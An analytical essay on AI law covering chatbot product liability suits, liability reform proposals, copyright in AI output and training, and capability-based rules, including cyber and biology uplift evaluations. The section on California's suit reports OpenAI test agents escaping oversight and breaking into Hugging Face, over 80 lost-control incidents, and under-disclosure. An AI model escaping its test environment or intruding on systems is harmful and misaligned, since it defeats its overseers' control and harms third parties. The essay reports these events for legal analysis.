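American product liability law is mostly state law, and much of it developed around physical objects. Florida follows a legal text whose examples of products include cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected product liability claims over violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons books.

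Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users chat with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that its chatbot was a service, so product liability didn't apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the app was a product for claims based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the characters' human mannerisms and the app's failure to check users' ages.

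The distinction between design and expression works well for an age check, which is a feature of the app regardless of what the characters say. It works less well for mannerisms, because a chatbot's mannerisms consist of words. If a developer trains a character to sound affectionate, an affectionate message is both a design choice and an expression.

The judge also let the negligence claim go ahead, reasoning that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control it. According to AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, the case also raised the question of whether a developer like Google can be liable for a language model as a component of somebody else's product, and the judge let that claim go ahead too.

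The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one may offer "false hope" to plaintiffs. He also thought such suits might eventually destroy the AI industry. Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so her case will not test either claim.

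Florida's attorney general raised the question in court again in June 2026 by suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit has ten counts and seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In the negligence count, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI didn't test ChatGPT adequately or warn people about its risks. For strict product liability, the state argues that ChatGPT fails both of the usual tests for a defective design, because ordinary consumers wouldn't expect a chatbot to suggest self-harm and because its dangers outweigh its benefits. To show the dangers, the state cites OpenAI's own warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Those warnings are weak evidence, since they concern future systems rather than the chatbot that Floridians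 were using.

The complaint calls ChatGPT a product in the strict liability count and an "online service" where it relies on children's privacy law. The two labels may be compatible, since Garcia's lawyers also argued that one app can have features of both. The label matters less for the state's main claims, because Florida's consumer protection law covers trade in "any good or service". The state can therefore sue over misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

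Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, each in its own courts. Republicans hold the attorney general's office in seven of them, including Kansas and Montana, and Arizona is the exception (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). These suits also rest on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

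Congress could settle the matter nationally, and senators have proposed opposite answers. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems for clients, if the developers publish certain information about the models. If a bookkeeper counted as a professional, the frontier developer would be immune and the firm would have to pay for the deleted records. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

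### Blaming the agent

Nobody in the records example would sue the agent, because it has no money and no legal existence. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, in lists that also cover things like animals and rivers. These rules are purely status-based and apply however capable a system becomes.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for the damage they cause. A company is a legal person too, and people can sue it because it has assets. An AI system with compulsory insurance could work similarly. But developers might use such systems to avoid liability, giving each agent a small insurance policy and leaving victims to claim against that. A ban on personhood would prevent this without determining which of the people behind an agent should pay.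 It would also change little for now, because American courts don't treat AI systems as persons. In Garcia's case, the judge remarked in a footnote that a chatbot isn't a person and so has no constitutional rights of its own.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with the same worry more directly. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the records example, the rule would apply to the firm, the software company and the developer, but each could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the mistake or that one of the others was at fault. The law treats the argument that the agent acted by itself differently from the argument that nobody could have predicted what it would do, but a jury may find them hard to tell apart.

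AB 316 applies only to AI. Defining its scope by what a system is causes little trouble here, because a defendant whose hand-written script deleted files would have no reason to claim that the script acted on its own.

### Strict liability for frontier AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a much stronger rule in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts or legislatures would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so developers would pay for the resulting harm even if they had been careful.

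Weil argues that negligence law is limited because courts can only consider precautions that somebody has thought of, and the most important ones for AI may not exist yet. Under strict liability, a developer pays for every accident, so it has a reason to look for new precautions and to delay a model if it finds none. Victims also do not have to show what the developer should have done.

A disaster might cost more than any company could pay, so Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer has $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer would expect to pay only $10 million of it, because it can't lose more than it has. If the same flaw also has a one in ten chance of causing a minor accident first, adding $9.9 billion to the damages for that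 accident would make up the missing $990 million (0.1 × $9.9 billion). Weil would also make developers carry insurance, so that the money is available and an insurer has a reason to examine the risks.

The calculation requires estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and juries would have to choose between experts whose estimates might differ a thousandfold. But even a rough figure would be closer to the real cost of the risk than the zero that current law usually implies.

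Dean Ball objects that strict liability encourages caution only if developers can reduce the risk. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* reports Ball's argument that developers can't predict in detail what an advanced system will do, so liability for everything it does might stop them from releasing it. Leicht adds that courts don't give developers credit for a system's benefits. The ability to explain things that makes a model a good tutor also makes it useful to criminals, and a developer can't use the benefits of tutoring to offset a claim over a crime.

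The unpredictability of AI systems is an argument for strict liability as well as against it. If nobody can foresee what a system will do, a negligence rule leaves victims to bear the losses from unforeseen harm, and it is hard to see why they should. The argument about benefits is a better objection to strict liability. A developer earns subscription fees from tutoring, but much of the value of a scientific discovery goes to people who never pay the developer. A developer that pays for all the harm its systems cause but receives only some of the benefits will release too little.

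Weil's proposal also needs a rule for when it applies. Courts are less likely to treat an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is common, and more than a billion people use AI. Training a frontier model is uncommon, but a court that relied on this would have to decide which models count as frontier models, using compute, capabilities or some other test. The bookkeeping firm's client might then recover everything if the agent ran on a frontier model and nothing if it ran on an older one, even if the agent made the same mistake.

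### Protection for certified developers

Under Ball's proposal, developers could choose to have private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, participating developers would be protected from tort claims (suits for harm, such as negligence claims) over their customers' misuse of their models.

The protection wouldn't cover the deleted records, because the bookkeeping firm used the agent as intended. Developers would still be liable under consumer protection and civil rights laws, so the state suits against OpenAI could largely go ahead. The scheme also excludes physical systems such as self-driving cars, which Ball thinks existing law suits reasonably well.

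Ball would authorise several certifying organisations so that they could compete on cost and methods. Competition also gives them a reason to be lenient, since developers can choose the least demanding one. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on government overseers who understand the work, and Ball argues for private certification partly on the grounds that government is too slow to do it. The scheme could also hurt people outside it, since someone defrauded by a criminal using a certified model could sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find.

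How many developers would join Ball's certification scheme depends on how much they fear being sued. It is unsettled whether a developer is liable to the victims of someone else's crime, so the scheme's protection from lawsuits might not be worth much today. It would be worth far more under strict liability, so legislators could combine the two proposals by making Weil's rule the default and letting developers limit their liability through Ball's certification.

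### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the state's filing, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The state sued under general laws rather than a law on AI. Its first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as when a factory pollutes a river.

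The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring.

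OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defence. A problem shared across an industry may be hard to solve, or several companies may be careless.

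Both laws apply to what a business does, whatever it makes, so neither claim requires the state to show that OpenAI's model exceeded a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that the company earned more than $500 million or that the attack was a reportable incident under SB 53. The state also doesn't have to show that the models were products or that OpenAI had released them to anyone. In the complaint's words, AI developers must act safely and lawfully "like any business". A university spin-off that let a small hacking program loose on the internet could face the same claims.

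The models' capabilities still matter as evidence, because a company that knows its software can find new security flaws and break into networks by itself has more reason to expect an escape to do damage. The state therefore has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate for those particular models, which takes far longer than counting operations.

The possible fines are small. Xinhua reports a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each incident were one violation by both defendants, the fines for 80 incidents would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices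 and change them. Such an order could restrict tests before they cause harm, which fraud and negligence law seldom do. A judge would then have to decide how a frontier laboratory should isolate and monitor its models. OpenAI can also dispute whether its private tests interfere with a public right.

The suit also depended on information that outsiders could easily have missed. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

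## Copyright in AI training and AI output

Copyright gives an author control over who may copy a work, for a limited time. AI raises the questions of whether anybody owns a picture or text that an AI system produced, and whether a developer may copy other people's works to train the system. In the United States, ownership follows a status-based rule, because it depends on who made the work. Training falls under a conduct rule, and whether it is lawful depends mostly on what the developer did with its copies and how that affected the market for the originals.

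### A machine listed as the author

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as the author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025.

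The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. A copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. Transferring a copyright requires a signature, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. A machine has no heirs, signature or intentions, and wherever the Act mentions machines it treats them as tools.

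Millett argued that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human, not that every author must fit each of these descriptions. Married American women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote copyrighted books while the law barred them from owning the copyrights. Companies own copyrights in what their employees write, but the Act says an employer is "considered the author", which assumes that a person wrote the work first.

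The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it, so the case leaves that question open. *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect, because the person who used the AI can be named as the author instead. But the Copyright Office also rejects some applications that name a person, so the harder question is how much that person has to contribute.

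### What a prompt contributes

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concluded that prompts alone don't make someone the author of the output, at least with the systems then available. Copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea but not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt supplies the idea and the system determines how to express it. Courts have treated people who commission art in much the same way. In 1988 an appeals court held that an organisation's detailed suggestions to a sculptor didn't make it an author of the sculpture.

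To illustrate, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture had the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" that the prompt specified. Gemini also added the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

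Repeated prompting does not strengthen a user's copyright claim, according to the Copyright Office, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that copyright depends on originality, not hard work. The Authors Guild compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until a good picture comes up. A publishers' association compared it to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it matches what they imagined. The roulette comparison fits better when the user chooses among finished pictures, and the painter comparison fits better when each step keeps most of the picture and changes one part. The Office accepts that tools for regenerating a selected region can give a user enough control.

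People can also get copyright in their own contributions to a picture. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and had an AI system turn it into something like a photograph. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible, but not the lighting or the realistic lips. Copyright can cover a creative arrangement of AI images in a comic book, but not the images themselves. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by the time of the report, and it saw no need for a new law.

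The Copyright Office treats getting different pictures from identical prompts as a sign that the user lacks control. This argument is weaker than its others, because some systems let the user fix a "seed", the number that starts the process, and get nearly the same picture every time. Being able to repeat the picture gives the user no more control over details such as a cat's pose. The better test, which the Office gives elsewhere, is how far a person determined what can be seen in the picture.

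### Oscar Wilde and the state fair

Courts faced a similar problem with cameras. In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies of it without permission. The company argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. In 1884 the Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and ruled for Sarony because he had, among other things, posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

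Jason Allen relies on that case. His picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", made with the image generator Midjourney, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He had used more than 600 prompts, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, and he argues that Midjourney is a creative tool like a camera. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* explains that the Office asked Allen to leave the Midjourney-generated parts out of his claim, and refused registration when he wouldn't. Allen sued. In January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold its decision. The case summary in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports its argument that Allen was claiming creative expression that Midjourney had produced. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) describes Allen's case as still undecided in July.

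Sarony arranged the scene himself before the camera recorded it, whereas Allen left the arrangement to Midjourney after describing what he wanted. On that comparison, the Office has the stronger argument. But copyright law now protects photographers much more broadly than *Burrow-Giles* required. Someone who takes a holiday snapshot usually gets a copyright, and so can a wildlife photographer whose fixed camera catches a passing fox. Allen can fairly ask why pointing a camera once is enough for copyright when revising a description 600 times is not. The Office answers that the photographer's choice of angle and exposure directly fixes something in the finished picture. That difference is real, but it would shrink if image generators followed instructions more exactly, and the Office says it might then reach a different conclusion.

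### Two identical pictures

Suppose a painter posts a scan of her painting of a lighthouse online. A man who has never seen it types one prompt into an image generator and, by coincidence, gets an identical image. In the United States, the painter has a copyright that lasts until 70 years after her death, but in the Copyright Office's view the man has no copyright in his image. A poster company that copies her file without permission infringes her copyright. If it copies his file instead, it owes neither of them anything, because it never copied her painting. The man hasn't infringed her copyright either, unless the generator reproduced her painting from its training data.

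Nobody can tell the two files apart by looking at them. They differ in how they were made, which the maker usually knows best. The Copyright Office already knew about Allen's picture because it had won a prize. Applicants must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and they can lose the registration if they knowingly lie, but only if someone discovers the lie. New York City's audit law for hiring tools has the same weakness.

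The man might do better in other countries.

| | The painting | An image from one prompt | An image from 150 prompts, then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Protected for the painter's life plus 70 years | Not protected | Prompts don't count in the Office's view, but creative edits by hand might |
| United Kingdom | Protected for the painter's life plus 70 years | Possibly protected for 50 years from its making | Protected, though for how long and in whose name may depend on the human contribution |
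| China, on the Beijing court's reasoning | Protected for the painter's life plus 50 years | Doubtful | Protected, with the user as author |

A 1988 UK statute covers works "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work as its author. For AI output, that could be the person who wrote the prompt or the company that built the generator. In a 2006 case about an arcade pool game, an English judge held that the programmer, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. That reasoning may not apply to AI output, because a person writing a prompt contributes much more than a player of the pool game. After a consultation in 2021, the UK's Intellectual Property Office found no case applying the provision to AI and left it in place because the effect of removing it was unclear. The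 government consulted on it again in December 2024.

Under the UK provision, courts don't have to measure human creativity, and owners of generated pictures would have less reason to hide how they made them. But it also gives 50 years of control over a picture that may have taken ten seconds to make, even though the usual reason for granting copyright is to encourage people to create things that are hard to make and easy to copy.

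The Beijing Internet Court started from the same premise as the American courts, that an author must be human, but reached the opposite result. In 2023 it held that a man was the author of a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had selected more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments, which the court regarded as personal expression. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts. Japan's official guidelines also treat the number of attempts and the user's selection among the results as relevant to authorship, whereas the US Copyright Office gives no weight to repeated attempts.

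### Books bought and books pirated

Developers train language models on copies of books and articles, usually without asking the authors. American law allows unlicensed copying if it is "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. None of the factors depends on whether the defendant's product is AI.

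Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over copies of their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. Judge William Alsup ruled on each act separately. He held that training the model was highly transformative and fair, and that scanning the purchased books was fair because it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. Keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair, even though Anthropic could have used some of the same books to train the same model lawfully.

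That last ruling exposed Anthropic to large damages. US law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work when the copying is wilful, so the total for about 480,000 books could have been anywhere from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, so no appeals court ruled in the case on whether training is fair use.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on data that included pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but suggested that similar training would be unlawful in many other cases. He thought a model trained on books could flood the market with competing books and so reduce what human authors earn, a harm known as market dilution. The 13 authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of this harm. The ruling didn't bind other authors, and it left open a claim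 that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria agreed that training a language model is highly transformative and that authors can't count the lost fee for a training licence as market harm. Chhabria treated downloading pirated books as a step towards training and judged the two together, while Alsup judged the pirated library on its own. Chhabria also accepted dilution as a harm that copyright addresses, and Alsup rejected it. Under Alsup's approach, developers know they should buy the books. Under Chhabria's, the result depends on how the model later affects the market, which a developer can hardly know before training.

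Neither ruling binds other courts, and judges have since been cautious. The film company Alcon sued Tesla over an image that resembled its film *Blade Runner 2049*. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the judge cited *Bartz* in saying that older cases may be of limited use, and held that fair use should not be decided until there was more evidence. The dilution theory was still unsettled in autumn 2026, when Law360's *IP Notebook* discussed it.

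### A search tool for lawyers

The only American appeals court to have ruled on AI training by then did so in a case about a much smaller system. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, adds "headnotes" to court opinions, which are short summaries of the points of law in each. A start-up called Ross Intelligence wanted to build a competing search tool. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that lawyers could type in a question and Ross's tool would return relevant passages from court opinions. The tool did not generate text. Ross trained it on questions and answers that a contractor had based on the headnotes.

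A trial judge ruled against Ross in February 2025, partly because Ross meant to compete with Westlaw. He also counted possible harm to a market for training data, which Alsup and Chhabria rejected four months later. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states, upheld the decision. According to Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training*, the judges had asked at the hearing what Ross copied, why, and whether its product competed with the original. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reported that the judges used that phrase to describe the dispute. The appeal concerned a partial ruling, so other parts of the dispute may still need a trial, although Ross has gone out of business.

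Ross's tool would have been far below any compute threshold, and it had no dangerous skills. Ross still lost its case, while Meta won with a far more capable system, because the legal test depended on competition with the work that each company had copied. A rule based on capability or size would have treated Meta's system more strictly than Ross's.

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The worry in his title has some basis. Ross's customers saw only the opinions, which anyone may copy, and never the headnotes. Ross therefore lost over purely internal copying, and AI companies say their own copying is internal too. But a chatbot has many uses that don't compete with any particular book, while Ross's product had one use, which competed directly with Westlaw.

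Critics also doubt that copyright protected much of what ROSS copied. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the "merger" doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. A one-sentence headnote restating a judge's ruling is a plausible example.

### Learning like a person

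AI companies often defend training by comparing it to reading. A novelist may read a thousand crime stories, absorb how they work and write another without paying anyone. Copyright doesn't protect facts, basic plots or style, so a company whose model learns only these has taken nothing that belongs to the authors. Alsup accepted much of this argument and compared the authors' complaint about competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many rival books.

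One reply is that training involves making copies, whereas reading doesn't. Part 3 of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* series, a report on training released in pre-publication form in May 2025, points out that a student can't copy a whole library and call it education. People also remember books imperfectly, while a developer starts from exact copies. The model may also retain some of the text. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because the models could reproduce them. The same month, a London judge held that the Stable Diffusion model was not a copy of the pictures used to train it.

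The copying argument works well against piracy but less well against a company that buys and scans every book. Comparing training to reading also obscures who makes the copies. The company makes them, not the model, and companies have never been free to photocopy whatever they want to learn from.

The other reply concerns scale. Someone who reads a book a week for 60 years finishes about 3,100, so Anthropic's seven million pirated copies would take more than 2,200 such lifetimes to read. Chhabria objected to Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren because one person with a trained model can produce countless competing works in very little time. This describes the danger to authors well, but it fits poorly with copyright law, which has never stopped a writer from outselling the people she learned from. To rely on it, courts would have to treat competition from new, non-infringing books as a harm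 caused by copying the old ones. That is a bigger step than Chhabria makes it sound, and a legislature may be better placed to take it.

### Who is mining, and who has objected

The EU settled part of this in advance with its 2019 copyright directive, which has two exceptions for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as universities and museums, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access copy works to mine them for any purpose, unless the owner has reserved the right in a suitable way, which for online material means a machine-readable one.

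If a newspaper's website carries a machine-readable notice refusing data mining, a university may still copy the articles to study how language changes, but a start-up may not copy them to train a commercial chatbot. If the newspaper removes the notice, the start-up may copy them too. Both organisations could run identical software on identical articles, so whether the copying is allowed depends partly on who is doing it and partly on whether the owner has refused.

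An exception that depends on the type of organisation encourages companies to work with organisations that qualify. The German non-profit LAION built a free dataset of almost six billion links to images with captions, and companies have used it to train image generators. A photographer sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check its caption. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that the research exception, Article 3 of the directive, covered the download, even though companies could use the dataset afterwards. Companies still need Article 4 for copies they make themselves. A research body also cannot rely on Article 3 if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

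Article 4 depends on owners knowing that they have to object and on miners looking for the objection. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these objections. The developer of a narrow search tool like Ross's would not need such a policy, but would still need an exception or a licence to copy in the EU. American website owners have less protection when a crawler ignores their objection. A site's robots.txt file tells crawlers what to leave alone, but in December 2025 a New York judge ruled in a case against OpenAI that ignoring the file doesn't violate the US ban on breaking through technical protections (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*). The owner can still sue over the copying, and the company can argue fair use.

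## When people or narrow tools have the same capability

Courts applied the same copyright test to Ross's search tool and Meta's language models, although Meta's models could do far more. By contrast, a person, a simple program and a frontier model can sometimes do the same dangerous thing, but most AI rules cover only some of them.

### Four ways to find a flaw

Suppose a flaw in a hospital's records program lets an outsider read every patient's file. A security consultant could find it by reading the code and noticing a missing check. A conventional scanner could find it by comparing the code with error patterns that programmers wrote. A start-up's small model, trained on examples of faulty code, could flag the same line. A frontier model could read the whole program, find the flaw and write an attack to prove it is real.

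The table applies six rules to them, one for each kind of trigger:

- The AI-status rule uses the EU's definition of an AI system.
- The compute rule starts at 10²⁶ operations.
- The developer rule starts at $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI.
- The capability rule covers AI models that can find serious unknown flaws in well-defended software.
- The use rule covers AI systems that people use to test hospital computers.
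- The conduct rule bans breaking into a computer without permission.

| | AI status | Compute | Developer | Capability | Use | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultant | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the consultant breaks in |
| Conventional scanner | Probably not | No | Only if a covered company makes it | No | Probably not | Yes, for whoever breaks in with it |
| Small specialised model | Yes | No | Only if a covered company makes it | Only if somebody tests it and it succeeds | Yes | Yes, for whoever breaks in with it |
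| Frontier model | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes, if tests show the ability | Yes | Yes, for whoever breaks in with it |

The capability rule covers only AI models, so it does not apply to the consultant, even if the consultant is better at the job than any model. If a legislature dropped that condition, a talented graduate would come under the rule just by learning the skill. Several US states require a licence to work as a locksmith, but not to know how locks open.

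The use rule includes a status condition, as do the EU's high-risk list and Colorado's new law. The EU list would probably not cover any of the four methods. It includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the AI Act's preamble excludes components meant only for cybersecurity.

The capability rule depends on tests, but nobody has to run them on the small model because it is far below the compute thresholds in EU and Californian law.

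Only the conduct rule applies to all four, and it prohibits breaking in but not finding the flaw. That is sensible because the hospital wants people to find and report its flaws, but it also means the law does nothing until somebody attacks.

Lawmakers can regulate hacking tools without mentioning AI. US export rules cover programs specially designed to deliver or control "intrusion software", with exceptions for sharing details of a flaw to get it fixed. A hand-written attack platform and one that contains a language model can therefore need the same licence.

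### How much better Mythos was

Treating the frontier model more strictly makes most sense if it can do something the other three can't. The Epoch AI review of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, separated finding a flaw from exploiting it, that is, working out how to use the flaw to crash or take control of a program.

Epoch estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, based on an index of about 15 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were level, partly because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both scored close to the maximum on older tests.

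The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos model, so much of the rise could have come from more searching. The start-up AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so AISLE's result doesn't show that the small models can find flaws as well as Mythos.

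Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was one of the hardest tests for the AI model Mythos Preview because other AI scanners had already checked curl's code. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the program's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

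Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms can save a lot of time. If the hospital's engineer needs an hour to check each report, a scanner with ten real flaws among 100 reports requires ten hours of checking per real flaw, while a tool with ten among 20 requires two.

IAPS, a policy institute, considers Claude Mythos Preview a significant advance in finding flaws as well as in attacking, citing both Anthropic's and independent assessments in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026). Epoch's more cautious reading is better supported because it allows for the extra spending. Nobody seriously disputes the gain in attacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step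 attacks.

A capability rule for hacking should therefore focus on exploiting flaws, where frontier models had a measurable lead. A rule about finding flaws would cover much older and smaller systems, and a lot of useful maintenance. The lead in exploiting flaws may not last, however. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), Western cybersecurity agencies believe that governments can no longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users. The person using the model also matters. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) found that results depended on how well people directed the models and checked their work.

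### Uplift and the human baseline

Researchers usually define "uplift" as a change in human capability or performance due to having AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). To measure it, they randomly divide similar people into two groups, give one group the AI and compare the results. The measured uplift depends heavily on what the group without AI, called the baseline, is allowed to use.

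*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, which found that chatbots gave novices little extra help. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Nobody taught either group the methods.

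Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The chatbot group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and tended to get further through each procedure. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots reduced success, to 2.62.

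Far fewer people finished than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is decent evidence that those chatbots did not have an enormous effect on those tasks, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift in computer-based work. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with chatbots and working with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each worked under one condition. Access to chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it compares the odds of a right answer rather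 than the percentages.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with chatbots scored 28%, novices without them 5% and experts without them 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may make the novices look better than they were. Chatbots alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that many people didn't use the systems as well as they could have.

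The one test in which chatbots didn't improve scores is especially useful for judging the baseline. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper that the task was based on, and people with chatbots scored 53% while people without them scored 58%. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the chatbots make this result harder to interpret. But the likely explanation is that chatbots had helped with other tasks partly by finding the right information, which a good librarian can also do.

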